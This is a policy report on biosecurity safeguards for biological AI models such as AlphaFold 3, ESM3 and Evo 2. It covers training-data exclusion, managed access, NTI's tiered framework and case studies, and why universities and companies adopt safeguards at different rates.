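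The Institute for Protein Design supports biosecurity measures at other stages. It calls for screening and logging all synthetic DNA, as Baker did in his 2024 editorial. Its former executive director, Lynda Stuart, co-chaired the National Academies study of AI and biosecurity.

NVIDIA tells users of its hosted version of RFdiffusion that they are responsible for obeying the law. Screening their requests as well would achieve little while anyone can download the model for free.

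### xTrimo and Profluent

Most of the models in Epoch AI's survey whose developers' locations are known come from the United States or China, so a review of American releases alone would miss a large part of the field. Epoch AI lists a 100-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model xTrimo among the largest models built for biology. It is more than twice the size of Evo 2 and slightly larger than the biggest ESM3.

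Epoch AI's report documents no data exclusion or risk assessment for xTrimo and does not describe its access terms. This is weak evidence of what xTrimo's developers did, because Epoch AI withholds most of its safeguard data. For the same reason, the public data is not enough to tell what Profluent, a US company that designs proteins with language models, has done. Neither developer should count as an example of following or ignoring the guidance.

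### NTI's six case studies

To prepare their framework, Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organizations that had introduced or considered managed access. They describe each organization without naming it.

| Organization | What it controls | Who can get access | Main reason for the limits | Reported costs and difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small international organization | Data and a tool from a study of DNA screening | Planned: users who pass checks and sign an agreement | Biosecurity | Staff time and possible legal fees |
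| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological AI | Partners who ask by email and receive a password | Protecting contributors' right to publish first | Legal and hosting fees, administration |
| US national laboratory | Data, design models and automated experiments for biodefence | Depends on the resource; vetted collaborators for the design models | Biosecurity, with funders generally deciding who needs vetting | No difficulty with money or staff |
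| International vaccine collaboration | Data and models concerning priority pathogens | Planned: vetted users around the world | Biosecurity | Export controls, legal liability and rules on human data |
| Funder and developer of health models | Databases, tools and foundation models | Some small models open to all; possible checks for others | Biosecurity | Little guidance on assessing risks or choosing safeguards |
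| US national laboratory | A detailed simulation of epidemics in the United States | Federal agencies, which receive results but not the model | Biosecurity, on the government sponsor's instructions | Heavy computing needs and few places to publish |

The small foundation's password requirement shows why an observer should be careful about inferring motives. The password is mainly there to give scientists who contribute new data time to publish their findings or apply for patents before others use the data. The foundation mostly works with people it already knows and has not felt a need for formal identity checks. For biosecurity, staff separately go through the datasets by hand and remove sequences that match known pathogens or toxins. This could affect many models, because every developer who trains on the cleaned data starts without those sequences.

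Some of the other restrictions came from contracts. Nearly all the organizations used outside data or tools and had to follow the original owners' licences. The licences could differ for every database, so one organization might have to apply several sets of rules to a single collection. Several interviewees wanted standard licences to reduce this work.

The biodefence laboratory had the most elaborate access controls in operation. It has published some of its data and tools in full, but plans to share its generative design models only with collaborators it has vetted, such as university groups and biotechnology companies. Some of its systems run experiments and feed the results back into a model. Outsiders can use these only at the laboratory, under staff supervision. The laboratory consulted biosecurity experts about the appropriate limits, but noted that no established method existed for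 making such decisions.

The other national laboratory controls access to its simulation even more tightly. When a federal agency wants to know how an outbreak might unfold, laboratory staff run the scenario and explain the results in briefings. The group considers its model riskier than published epidemic models because it contains detailed information about US geography and population. It said the decision about access would have been much harder without the sponsor's clear instructions. The simulation predicts how disease spreads through a population, so it isn't a biological foundation model, but developers of such models could use the same arrangement.

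The health funder had gone furthest in assessing its own models, evaluating them in detail with biosecurity experts. It released some of its smaller models in full. For riskier ones, it was considering an API that would require academic credentials, with separate rules for people who wanted the code or training data. It was also writing its own licence and biosecurity training materials, which it hoped to share with other developers.

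Carter and Butchello describe the kinds of cost involved in managed access but give no amounts, so a developer could not use the case studies to budget for it. They also chose organizations that were already interested in managed access, so the cases can't show how common it is, though they are useful for learning how it works in practice.

Some companies have similar controls for commercial reasons. Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio, for example, sell access to collections of biological AI tools through simple websites. Carter and Butchello note that such companies did not build their platforms to reduce biosecurity risks, though their access practices may meet some of the same needs.

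### Two institutional arrangements

#### Microsoft and IBBIS

Microsoft arranged with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works on standards for DNA screening, to manage access to data and tools from a screening study published in *Science* in 2025. The study team decided that some of these materials could help people do harm as well as improve security. In October 2025, Microsoft announced a tiered access system that would let researchers use the materials without making them available for everyone to download.

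The small international organization in NTI's case studies also had materials from a study of DNA screening, and may be part of the same project. It planned to verify each applicant's identity and connection to the life sciences, and to ask why they wanted the materials. Applicants would then sign an agreement whose terms depended on what they had requested. The organization was still working out the details at the time of the interview.

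In this case the motive was clearly biosecurity, since the team had no product to protect and wanted to publish its work and get feedback on it. But it is uncertain how well the system works. In January 2026, Carter and Butchello described it as recently announced and did not report whether any researchers had received materials through it.

Microsoft also helped pay for RFdiffusion3, a design model that anyone can download. These choices are compatible if the model poses much less risk than the study materials.

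#### CEPI's platform

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases, has promised a platform to provide broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello reported this as a commitment and did not describe a working service.

A funder like CEPI has an advantage in running such a platform because it already knows many of the likely users. It can use a grant or an existing collaboration to confirm who a researcher is and why they need a tool. A platform open to strangers would have to check both from scratch, which is especially hard for the riskiest tools.

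CEPI would still need a way to vet researchers it doesn't fund. The vaccine collaboration in NTI's case studies, which closely resembles CEPI, expected users worldwide and wanted every responsible researcher to have fair access. It planned to include rules on responsible sharing in its contracts with the groups it funds. But export controls may apply to some of its databases and models, which could make them hard to share abroad, even with researchers who pass every check.

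## Did outside guidance cause these safeguards?

Outside guidance probably had some influence on the safeguards for AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2, but no developer appears to have said publicly that a biosecurity organization's recommendation changed its decision. The evidence is strongest for Evo 2, because people who write such guidance worked on the model. It is weakest for the limits on access to AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, which commercial interests explain at least as well as outside guidance does.

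### What the developers could have read

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | NTI publishes its first report on AI and the life sciences | Guidance |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Government |
| February 2024 | The first Evo model comes out, trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes | Release |
| March 2024 | Protein designers publish the 2024 pledge | Pledge |
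| May 2024 | Google DeepMind opens AlphaFold Server | Release |
| June 2024 | EvolutionaryScale announces ESM3 | Release |
| August 2024 | CLTR publishes its method of risk assessment, and Bloomfield and colleagues call for mandatory evaluations | Guidance |
| November 2024 | NTI publishes its report on guardrails | Guidance |
| November 2024 | Google DeepMind shares AlphaFold 3's code, and its weights on request | Release |
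| December 2024 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advises the US AI Safety Institute | Guidance |
| January 2025 | The new US administration revokes the executive order | Government |
| February 2025 | The Arc Institute releases Evo 2 | Release |
| September 2025 | CLTR and RAND Europe publish the Global Risk Index | Guidance |
| January 2026 | NTI publishes its managed access framework | Guidance |
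| May 2026 | Biohub releases ESMC 6B | Release |

AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2 all came out before the Global Risk Index and NTI's framework, so their developers could only have followed earlier, more general advice.

The dates also make some kinds of influence unlikely. In November 2024, NTI suggested leaving out data on viruses and toxins, but the developers of the first Evo model and ESM3 had already done so. Evo 2 came out about eleven weeks after Johns Hopkins sent its advice, but training took several months, so the developers had almost certainly chosen the data before Johns Hopkins sent its advice. They could still have used the advice when they tested the finished model.

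### What each developer did

In this table, "done" means that the measure covers every version of the model that outsiders can use.

| Model | Data exclusion | Restricted access | Published risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Not documented: DeepMind does not list it among its measures | Done: a hosted server, and weights only for approved non-commercial researchers | Partly done: DeepMind published a summary of its reasoning but not the assessment |
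| ESM3 | Partly done: documented for the small open version only | Partly done: the larger versions are hosted, but anyone can download the small one | Partly done: test results and an outside review, for the small version only |
| Evo 2 | Done: no viruses that infect eukaryotes | Not done: anyone can download the weights, code and data | Partly done: test results and methods, but no full analysis of how someone might misuse the model |

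No developer took all three measures in full. Arc and EvolutionaryScale excluded data from the training of the models they released openly. DeepMind kept control of its weights and documented no data exclusion.

The differences among the three developers' safeguards are only weak evidence against outside influence, because the early guidance offered several possible safeguards and a developer could follow it by choosing one. We would expect the safeguards to be more alike if the three had worked from one detailed set of recommendations.

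### How the releases compare with NTI's 2026 levels

NTI has not rated these models. The placements below are based on this report's reading of the examples Carter and Butchello give for each level.

| Model | Likely level | Who could have the weights under the framework | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 1, very low | Anyone | More restricted than asked: approved non-commercial researchers only |
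| ESM3-open | 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Less restricted than asked: no check of a user's affiliation |
| Larger ESM3 versions | 2, possibly 3 | Identifiable, legitimate users, who at level 3 also need a reason | More restricted than asked: no release of the weights |
| Evo 2 | 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Less restricted than asked: anyone can download them |

AlphaFold 3 could arguably belong at level 2. The tool NTI uses as an example of level 1 indicates whether a protein will interact with other molecules, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the full structure they form together, including any DNA or RNA. It also works across many kinds of organism, which Carter and Butchello treat as a reason to consider a higher level. At level 2, DeepMind's arrangement of a server for almost everyone and weights for people who pass a check would nearly match the framework. The main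 difference would be that DeepMind refuses the weights to scientists at companies.

The versions of ESM3 may belong at different levels. Hayes et al. designed their fluorescent proteins with the 7-billion-parameter version, which stayed on the company's servers. This evidence might raise that version's rating, but it doesn't directly concern ESM3-open. Performance also varied with size. On a set of difficult design tasks, the 98-billion-parameter version solved 65.5% after extra training to favour successful designs, compared with 18.8% for a 1.4-billion-parameter version. If the larger versions belong at level 3, NTI would want even API users to show who they are and where they work. EvolutionaryScale's announcement described no such check.

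Evo 2 closely matches NTI's level 2 example, except that the example has no experimental validation and Evo 2 now has some. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports experiments confirming that the model could help design DNA with a chosen pattern of accessibility, meaning how easily a cell's machinery can reach each stretch. The phage study added evidence about whole genomes. These results might justify a higher rating, although neither study involved viruses that infect humans.

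The framework has no rule for data exclusion, but excluding data is a reason for a lower rating because it removes a dangerous ability. *The time window before biological AI spreads* cites Evo 2's poor results on human viruses as evidence that the choice of training data shapes what a model can do. By this reasoning, Evo 2 and ESM3-open could both belong at level 1, where the framework allows anyone to have the weights.

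But each exclusion covers only some hazards and may not last after people modify the model. Without a published analysis of the remaining risks, level 2 is the more cautious reading for both.

### How strong is the evidence of influence?

A safeguard's similarity to outside guidance is the weakest evidence that the guidance caused it, because a developer can arrive at the same measure independently. For example, DeepMind's checks on people who want AlphaFold 3's weights resemble NTI's level 2 checks but came first.

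Citing guidance shows that a developer knew about it, but the developer might have chosen the same safeguards without it. Consulting or crediting biosecurity experts is stronger evidence of outside influence, because the experts had a chance to change the plan. A dated record of a plan that changed after advice would be stronger still, but none of the three developers has published one.

#### AlphaFold 3: citations and consultation

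Griffin and colleagues cite publications by NTI, CLTR, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and a US commission on biotechnology. They report that DeepMind contributed to NTI's then-new AI Bio Forum and to the Frontier Model Forum. DeepMind also belonged to the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, a government advisory group. Griffin and colleagues write that they had "learnt a lot from these initiatives" but do not explain what they learned or what they did differently as a result.

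The citations mostly support a general account of the debate. Griffin and colleagues do not link any of these publications to the decision to release AlphaFold 3 or to limit access to it. They say more generally that "emerging governance practices" informed their measures.

The trial that blocks some viral sequences on the server has a clearer outside source. Griffin and colleagues describe screening users' requests as "proposed in the community" and compare it with the way DNA suppliers screen orders. DeepMind therefore seems to have adopted an outside idea, although the paper doesn't identify who proposed it. This is the best evidence that guidance influenced AlphaFold 3, but it concerns only a small trial.

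#### ESM3: a government list and unnamed experts

The principles Hayes et al. say they followed can't fully explain why they excluded data, because those principles came from fellow scientists and did not call for the exclusion.

The choice of what to exclude has a more specific source, the US health department's advice to DNA suppliers about the Select Agents and Toxins List. This is the clearest case among the three models of a published biosecurity document helping to determine a safeguard's details. But a government department wrote the advice for companies that sell DNA, so it does not count as outside guidance to AI developers.

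Hayes et al. also thank two groups of experts in their acknowledgements. One gave feedback on the company's approach to responsible development, and the other reviewed the risks and benefits of releasing ESM3-open. The first group is more relevant here because its members may have advised on what the safeguards should be. The acknowledgements name neither group, so outsiders can't check whether any of these experts worked for a biosecurity organization.

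#### Evo 2: advisers inside the project

The evidence is strongest for Evo 2, because Brixi and colleagues name the experts who worked with them on the data exclusion and the tests. Three of these experts, Ng, Pannu and Hernandez-Boussard, had co-written the August 2024 *Science* article on governance.

The experts probably influenced the tests more than the original decision to exclude viruses, which the developers carried over from the first Evo model. Pannu had been writing about how to evaluate biological models, and Johns Hopkins had recommended the viral part of a standard benchmark as a safety test. Brixi and colleagues then reported tests on viral proteins. The content and timing of these tests, and the people involved, all suggest outside influence.

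Advisers may have influenced the original exclusion too. According to a note in Bloomfield and colleagues' article, Ng and Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote the paper on the first Evo model. They could have helped choose its training data months before their *Science* article appeared. If they did, they influenced the exclusion by working with the developers, not by publishing a recommendation.

### Other explanations

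#### Commercial interest

Commercial interest explains many of the access limits. DeepMind said it restricted AlphaFold 3 to protect Isomorphic Labs' drug discovery business. EvolutionaryScale's original licence for ESM3-open prohibited using the model for drug development or selling access to it through an API. The licence also barred using the model to train a similar one, even for non-commercial purposes. That last rule protects the company from competitors but does little to prevent misuse, since someone planning harm could use the original model.

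The ESM team made a more open release after it joined the nonprofit Biohub, which also supports this explanation. But the team may have become more confident about the risks by then.

Carter and Butchello view such restrictions more generously, writing that companies often consider security and potential misuse when making decisions about access. They cite DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 and EvolutionaryScale's announcement of ESM3 as evidence. These sources show that the companies considered misuse, but not that this concern determined who got access.

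Commercial interest doesn't explain the data exclusions well, since they had no obvious business benefit.

#### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order gave developers a legal reason to pay attention to biosecurity. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the order made biological threats a focus for testing AI models. The order also set the lower computing threshold for biological models that Johns Hopkins later adopted. Developers of models above the threshold had to report to the government, but the order did not require them to exclude data or keep model weights private.

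The largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models exceeded the threshold, but the first Evo model and ESM3-open were well below it. Their developers excluded viral data from these two smaller models even though the reporting duty did not apply to them.

The order may still have had an indirect effect. Griffin and colleagues mention it, along with the commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House in July 2023, as a sign of growing attention to biosecurity. Developers might also have acted early because they expected stricter rules. But Arc kept the data exclusion when it released Evo 2 a month after the order was revoked, and Biohub was still assessing its models in 2026. The order was therefore not necessary for these measures to continue.

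#### Journals

Pressure from journals is a better explanation for developers' openness than for their safeguards. According to Carter and Butchello, most scientific journals and many funders expect researchers to share their data and tools. Some of their interviewees had negotiated with publishers over which materials to release and which to control. A developer who follows advice to restrict a model may therefore find it harder to publish.

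*Nature* made an exception to its code-sharing rules when it published AlphaFold 3 without the code. The protest that followed worked against restriction, leading DeepMind to promise academics the weights. Evo 2's developers had made everything public a year before *Nature* published the paper, so the journal's rules were not the immediate reason for the open release, though the developers may have expected to need open code eventually.

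#### The developers' own judgement and one another's example

DeepMind began considering biosecurity in 2020, when, according to Griffin and colleagues, such discussions were rare. NTI's first report on the subject appeared three years later. Guidance may have shaped how DeepMind assessed AlphaFold 3, but it can't have prompted the company's original interest.

EvolutionaryScale's filter also followed from its scientists' own research. Hayes et al. cite the ESM-2 paper to explain why the filter should work, and several of them had helped write that paper, so they could have thought of the filter themselves. Carter and Butchello, who cite EvolutionaryScale as an example, describe well-resourced developers' assessments as ad hoc and specific to their own tools. That suggests the developers had no common outside method to follow.

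Developers also learn from one another. *Protein Set Transformer* opens its discussion of risk with the viral block on AlphaFold Server and the data exclusions for Evo and ESM3-open. Its developers kept viral data in their own model, but they felt they should explain themselves against the standard that other developers' precautions had set.

The Evo and ESM3 teams had a more direct connection. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute was a co-author of the ESM3 paper and a board observer at EvolutionaryScale. He could have told EvolutionaryScale about the exclusion, since the first Evo model had come out four months before ESM3. But the ESM3 paper credits him with work on the fluorescent protein experiments, not on responsible development.

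### When guidance followed practice

Some of the agreement between guidance and practice exists because advisers learned from developers. Carter and Butchello describe the access arrangements for AlphaFold 3 and ESM3 and call their framework "consistent with these existing tiered approaches". The framework also draws on their six case studies. A release that predates the framework may match it because Carter and Butchello approved of what the developer had done.

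Data exclusion has a similar history. The Evo team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Johns Hopkins later praised that decision, and the 2026 proposal on data governance later used the same category. EvolutionaryScale also evaluated its filtered model before Johns Hopkins recommended that kind of test.

Developers have also helped write guidance. Griffin and colleagues say that DeepMind contributed to some of the recent publications on AI and biosecurity, but don't specify which. More than 30 people contributed to NTI's framework, including Ian Haydon of the Institute for Protein Design and Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy behind Biohub. Pannu, who had previously worked on Evo 2, also contributed. Their involvement makes the advice more practical, but it also makes it difficult to separate outsiders' influence from the developers' own.

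Biohub's release of ESMC 6B in May 2026 is a better test of NTI's influence, because it came four months after the framework. Biohub could also consult Pannu, who knew the guidance well. Biohub's risk assessment and the managed access on its platform fit NTI's advice. But NTI would accept openly released weights only for a level 1 tool, and a broad protein model looks more like level 2. If the framework influenced this release, it affected Biohub's platform more than its decision about the weights.

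## Why do universities and companies differ?

Companies usually have more money for safeguards than university laboratories, few of which can afford to check users for years. Companies also often profit from restricting access, while academic careers depend on sharing work. But no published survey seems to compare how often universities and companies adopt safeguards, so the evidence of a difference comes from interviews and individual releases.

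### Who builds the models

In its 2026 survey, Epoch AI found that universities produced the vast majority of published biological AI models, followed by research institutes and corporations. It treats this as a broad pattern because it had information on the developers' organizations for only about 72% of the models. Corporations were far more prominent among the 72 notable models, probably in part because these include about 22 frontier LLMs, which companies make. Epoch AI does not report the split with the LLMs excluded.

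University laboratories can compete in biology because most of the models are small, typically with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. Epoch AI believes a lack of good data holds the field back more than a lack of computing power. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that rules written for large language models might work less well for biological design tools, because these need less computing power and their developers often make them open source.

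Epoch AI has the data to calculate safeguard rates by type of developer but has not published the rates. A simple comparison would be misleading because frontier LLMs make up about 21 of the 38 models with safeguards. Companies would look more careful than universities even if their protein and DNA models were no better protected. A fair comparison would leave out the LLMs, but only about 17 models with safeguards would remain, too few for firm conclusions about several types of developer.

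Many models also have more than one type of developer. Scientists from a nonprofit institute, a chip company and several universities built Evo 2, and MIT worked with a drug company on Boltz-2.

### What NTI's interviews can show

The most detailed evidence on the causes comes from Carter and Butchello's interviews for NTI. They spoke to developers and funders at six organizations that had introduced or considered managed access, then asked 15 more people about managed access and an early draft of the framework.

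None of the six organizations was an ordinary university laboratory or a drug company. Carter and Butchello rely partly on earlier studies and on the later interviews to describe the difficulties academic developers face. Academics from several universities took part in the project, but the report does not attribute views to individuals and usually describes the number who held a view as "several" or "many". The interviews are therefore better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

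### The cost of checking users

A developer pays once to train a model but keeps paying for access controls as long as people use it. The smaller organizations that Carter and Butchello interviewed mentioned cloud computing fees and legal fees for writing licences. They also needed staff to set up the system and check each new user. The national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures to manage access even to very large models.

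In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) calls cost the most significant practical barrier for academics. A university group that wanted to offer hosted access would have to pay for servers and build and maintain the API, probably without extra money or staff.

#### A small laboratory with a registration form

Suppose a university laboratory has built a general protein model at level 2 (low risk) in NTI's framework and wants to give the weights only to identifiable, legitimate users. The numbers in this example are invented.

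The laboratory doesn't need to build its own website, because the hosting platform Hugging Face lets developers require users to register and accept a licence. But the licence should allow users to share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and no standard licence does this. The professor asks the university's legal office to write one.

In the first year after the release, 1,000 people apply for access. Software confirms their email addresses and approves the 700 who have one from a recognized institution. A postdoctoral researcher has to check the other 300 by looking up their organizations and reading their explanations of where they work. At 15 minutes each, this takes 75 hours, or about two working weeks. These applicants are also the hardest to judge, since some work at new companies or at institutions the researcher has never heard of. Rivera warns that developers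 may not know whom to trust, and that their decisions could make access to scientific tools less equal.

Three years later the grant ends and the researcher leaves for another job. Applications keep arriving, but nobody has been hired to read them. The professor can do the checks herself, stop accepting applications, or remove the form and let everyone download the weights. If she stops accepting applications, new users can't get the model. Curtis and colleagues, who work with the Rosetta Commons, warned the US government that mandatory access controls could have this result for small academic groups. If she removes the form, she can't reverse the decision.

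If a laboratory offers its model only through a hosted server, the model goes offline when the laboratory stops paying for the server, and scientists who relied on it have to find another tool. A laboratory that wants its model to stay available after its grant ends therefore has a good reason to publish the weights at the start.

Applicants for a riskier model would each take more work to check. If the stricter checks at level 3 took half an hour per applicant, 1,000 applicants a year would take 500 hours, roughly a quarter of a full-time job. Carter and Butchello expect developers to need extra resources and continuing support for checks at levels 3 and 4.

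Cost is a weaker excuse for having no checks at all. Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought a simple registration process could reduce risk without burdening users much, although Carter and Butchello add that institutions with little money or high staff turnover might struggle to maintain one. A laboratory could at least ask users to register on an existing platform, as EvolutionaryScale did for ESM3-open.

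Few academic developers exclude data, and uncertainty about what to exclude and the harm to legitimate research on viruses are more likely reasons than upkeep. Excluding data needs no upkeep, because developers would only have to do it once, before training.

### Who can assess the risk?

Google DeepMind has a team whose job includes assessing new models, and the well-funded nonprofit Biohub has set up a safety team. A typical university laboratory has no such team, so its scientists must assess a model's risk themselves or find someone to help.

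University developers may know a lot about proteins but very little about weapons. Curtis and colleagues wrote that a useful evaluation requires understanding who might plausibly misuse a model, including their skills, motives and resources. They considered working this out "beyond our purview", even though they had help from a large community of protein modellers.

A laboratory can't simply copy another developer's tests either. RFdiffusion, for example, produces the backbone of a new protein, while ProteinMPNN takes a backbone and suggests amino acid sequences that might fold into it. Curtis and colleagues argue that no single test could cover tools with such different inputs and outputs. Chatbots are easier to compare because they all answer questions in ordinary language.

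But a university team can do a basic assessment without a safety department. According to Curtis and colleagues, the University of Wisconsin–Madison scientists who built *Protein Set Transformer* counted how many sequences in their training data were on various watchlists, such as the US list of bioterrorism agents. They also asked independent experts to consider the model's impact before releasing it. One of the developers, Anthony Gitter, later gave feedback on NTI's framework.

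This kind of work requires knowing the training data and having a few suitable contacts. It is less thorough than the full assessment that NTI recommends, but most developers have published nothing comparable. Lack of expertise therefore explains weak assessments better than it explains missing ones.

### What developers gain from sharing or restricting

#### Academic rewards

University scientists need to publish, and restricting a model makes that harder because most journals and many funders expect open data and tools. According to Carter and Butchello, the national laboratory that restricted its epidemic simulation found very few journals willing to accept papers based on it.

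Universities reward more than publication. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees, describes how such committees took years to recognize the value of open-source software. They now give credit for code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face. The academic predicts that most committees would not see a managed access release as a comparable achievement, and worries that NTI's recommendations will have difficulty gaining acceptance in academic laboratories. The post reflects one person's experience, but it identifies an incentive that NTI's report largely overlooks.

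Scientists also want other people to use their work, and Rivera writes that academics often release models openly for this reason. Other researchers may want to fine-tune a model with their own data or combine it with other software, which they usually can't do through a basic API. A restricted model may therefore attract fewer users and citations.

A laboratory that restricts its model for safety might not get credit for being responsible. In a survey of the Rosetta Commons community, Curtis and colleagues found that most respondents did not believe developers' safety justifications for limiting access to protein design tools. Some suspected companies of using biosecurity as a pretext for protecting their commercial interests. A university group with no product to sell might be more convincing, but it would still have to justify the restrictions to sceptical colleagues.

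#### Commercial rewards

A company that sells access to a model has to stop people from getting it free. The drug company Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform, for example, gives biotech companies access to models trained on Lilly's own research data. Benchling (2026), whose software will connect its customers to the platform, says the data represent more than $1 billion of research investment. Lilly would have good reason to control access to such models even if they posed no biosecurity risk.

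Commercial controls also make biosecurity checks easier. A company that sells access already has accounts, contracts and payment details, so it knows who most of its customers are and could easily ask what their work is for. The university laboratory in the earlier example had to set all of this up for a model that earned no money.

Governments can be valuable customers too. OpenAI offers a restricted life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, and has started sponsoring access for vetted outside developers so they can build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. R&D World reports that the company is also opening the model to selected public-health and biodefence partners in the US and allied governments. OpenAI already had a $200 million pilot with the US Defense Department. Strict vetting probably helps a company win such customers, whereas a university laboratory that gives its model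 away has no sales to protect.

### Liability and regulation

Large companies may also have more to lose if someone misuses their models. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an article by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, argues that frontier developers already risk legal action if their models contribute to harm. A scandal could also hurt sales of a company's other products. A small laboratory has less money that anyone could sue for, although its university would still want to avoid a scandal.

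These pressures are easier to see for frontier LLMs than for models of proteins or DNA. There is little public evidence that fear of a lawsuit has led any developer of a biological foundation model to add a safeguard.

Legal worries can discourage access controls. The small foundation that Carter and Butchello interviewed was concerned about its liability for the datasets it shared, and the vaccine collaboration had similar concerns as a funder. An organization that manages access has to write conditions and make sure users follow them. It is much simpler for a laboratory to publish a model under the MIT licence, which disclaims liability in one paragraph, and leave users to take responsibility for what they do. This may not protect the laboratory in every case.

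Regulation has also put more pressure on large developers. According to Rivera, AlphaFold 3 used 1.38 × 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations in training, just above the reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. The first RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, used 2.14 × 10<sup>20</sup>, about 650 times less. The order, which has not been in effect since January 2025, applied to universities as well as companies, but most academic models fell below its computing threshold.

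### Developers that don't fit the pattern

If money and expertise were enough to make a developer restrict its models, all the developers in this table would have done so.

| Developer | Could it afford access controls? | Did it have a commercial reason to restrict? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute (Evo 2) | Probably | No | Excluded viral data, then released everything |
| National laboratories in NTI's case studies | Yes | No | Restrict their riskier tools |
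| Meta (ESM-2) | Yes | Weak: it did not sell drugs or protein models | Released the weights to everyone |
| Isomorphic Labs (IsoDDE) | Yes | Yes | Keeps the model private |

Arc could support a training run of several months, so it could probably have afforded a registration system. It relied instead on excluding data from training, which needs no upkeep after release.

Universities employ many people who understand biosecurity, but these people rarely work in the laboratories that build the models. The specialists who investigated the safety of Arc's Evo 2, for example, came from Stanford. According to Curtis and colleagues, the developers of the first Evo model had also consulted specialists in fields such as epidemiology about misuse, health inequality and environmental harm.

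The national laboratories restricted access even though they had no product to protect. They already had secure facilities and procedures for vetting visitors, and their funders told them what to restrict or whom to vet. Few university laboratories get such clear instructions from their funders.

Some companies release their models openly. ByteDance and Chai Discovery have published alternatives to AlphaFold 3, and Rivera describes a similar trend among language models, where Meta, IBM and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released weights. A company can afford to do this if it makes its money elsewhere. NVIDIA, which helped build Evo 2, sells the processors that people use to run such models, so it may benefit when more scientists can download them. However, Rivera notes that leading language model developers, including some that publish their weights, keep details of their training data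 private to stay ahead of competitors.

Companies that publish nothing are the hardest to classify. Outsiders can't get the models that a drug company builds for its own use, but they also don't know whether the company has assessed what its own staff could do with them. A comparison of universities with companies therefore covers only the companies that choose to publish, and their practices may not be typical.

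These cases suggest that a developer is most likely to restrict access when it can bear the consequences and someone it depends on, such as an investor, customer or government sponsor, wants it to. Companies are more often in that position than university laboratories.

### Remedies for academic developers

#### Shared platforms

A shared platform could take over the hosting and user checks that small laboratories can't maintain. NTI proposed setting one up in November 2024, according to its announcement of that year's guardrails report. The platform was still a plan in February 2026, when Jaime Yassif wrote for NTI that the organization would next define a clear set of risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

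The vaccine funder CEPI has a more detailed plan, for a platform it calls the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. CEPI describes managed access as the foundation, supplemented by cybersecurity, risk assessments of data and models, and possibly an AI agent that monitors for suspicious use. It is still developing these protections and expects the details to change. The platform might help laboratories that already work with CEPI, but other laboratories would need another host.

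Rivera suggests using the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have powerful computers and experience protecting classified research. He does not think current biological design tools generally need managed access, but he wants the infrastructure to be ready for riskier ones. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that scientists in other countries might be reluctant to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee also feared that some scientists would not want to identify themselves, in case their research interests led to funding cuts or intimidation.

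A platform could also save work by checking each person only once. Rivera recommends the "passport" system used by All of Us, a US programme that gives researchers access to people's genomic and medical data. Before researchers can use its more sensitive data, their institution must sign an agreement, and they must complete training, pass an exam and accept a code of conduct. They then describe each new project but don't have to reapply for access. If developers of biological models accepted such a passport, the small laboratory in the example could approve most applicants immediately. Scientists whose institutions had not signed an agreement would still need another way to get access.

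Some academic services already do simpler checks. Galaxy, a widely used platform for analysing biological data, looks for an institutional affiliation before letting people use some of its tools. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees cited it as an example of how hosted tools can reach more scientists.

A shared platform might also improve academic rewards by showing developers how many people use their models, which they could present to a promotion committee as evidence of impact. But interviewees expected a platform to be expensive, because it would need computers, software maintenance and user support. If a short grant paid for the platform, it could close for the same reason as a single laboratory's server, and many models would go offline at once.

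#### Standard licences

Standard licences should be easier to provide because lawyers could write them once for everyone. Carter and Butchello found in January 2026 that no templates existed for biological AI tools, and they asked funders to pay for some. A template would have spared the small laboratory a long wait for its legal office, but someone would still have had to check the applicants.

#### Journal exceptions

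Journals could let authors restrict the parts of a model that pose a risk. Carter and Butchello suggest that reviewers may be able to judge a developer's contribution from the code alone, in which case the developer could withhold the weights. But the dispute over AlphaFold 3 showed that many scientists also want to test a model's predictions, which requires the weights or a flexible hosted version. One participant in NTI's project suggested that journals run or support managed access platforms, which would let reviewers test a model without making it public.

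Slides published by the National Academies list key needs for managed access, including agreement with journals on how to share research. So far, the clearest examples of journals accepting restricted sharing are individual exceptions. *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, and *Science* published Microsoft's study of DNA screening even though some of its materials are available only to approved researchers. Both exceptions went to large companies with well-known scientists and the resources to negotiate. Without a written policy that applies to everyone, a little-known university group might find it harder to get the same treatment.

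#### Legal incentives

SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or uses, and protect developers from liability if they submit their models for testing and fix the problems found. These measures would mainly influence companies, which sell to the government and worry about lawsuits. A laboratory that gives its model away would have less to gain, unless its funder also paid for the evaluation.

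## Why do some scientists reject parts of the guidance?

A developer who doesn't follow a recommendation may have considered it and disagreed. Some scientists have published objections to computing thresholds, refusals, and restrictions on access and data. They generally accept that biological models could be misused but doubt that the benefits of these measures outweigh the harm to research.

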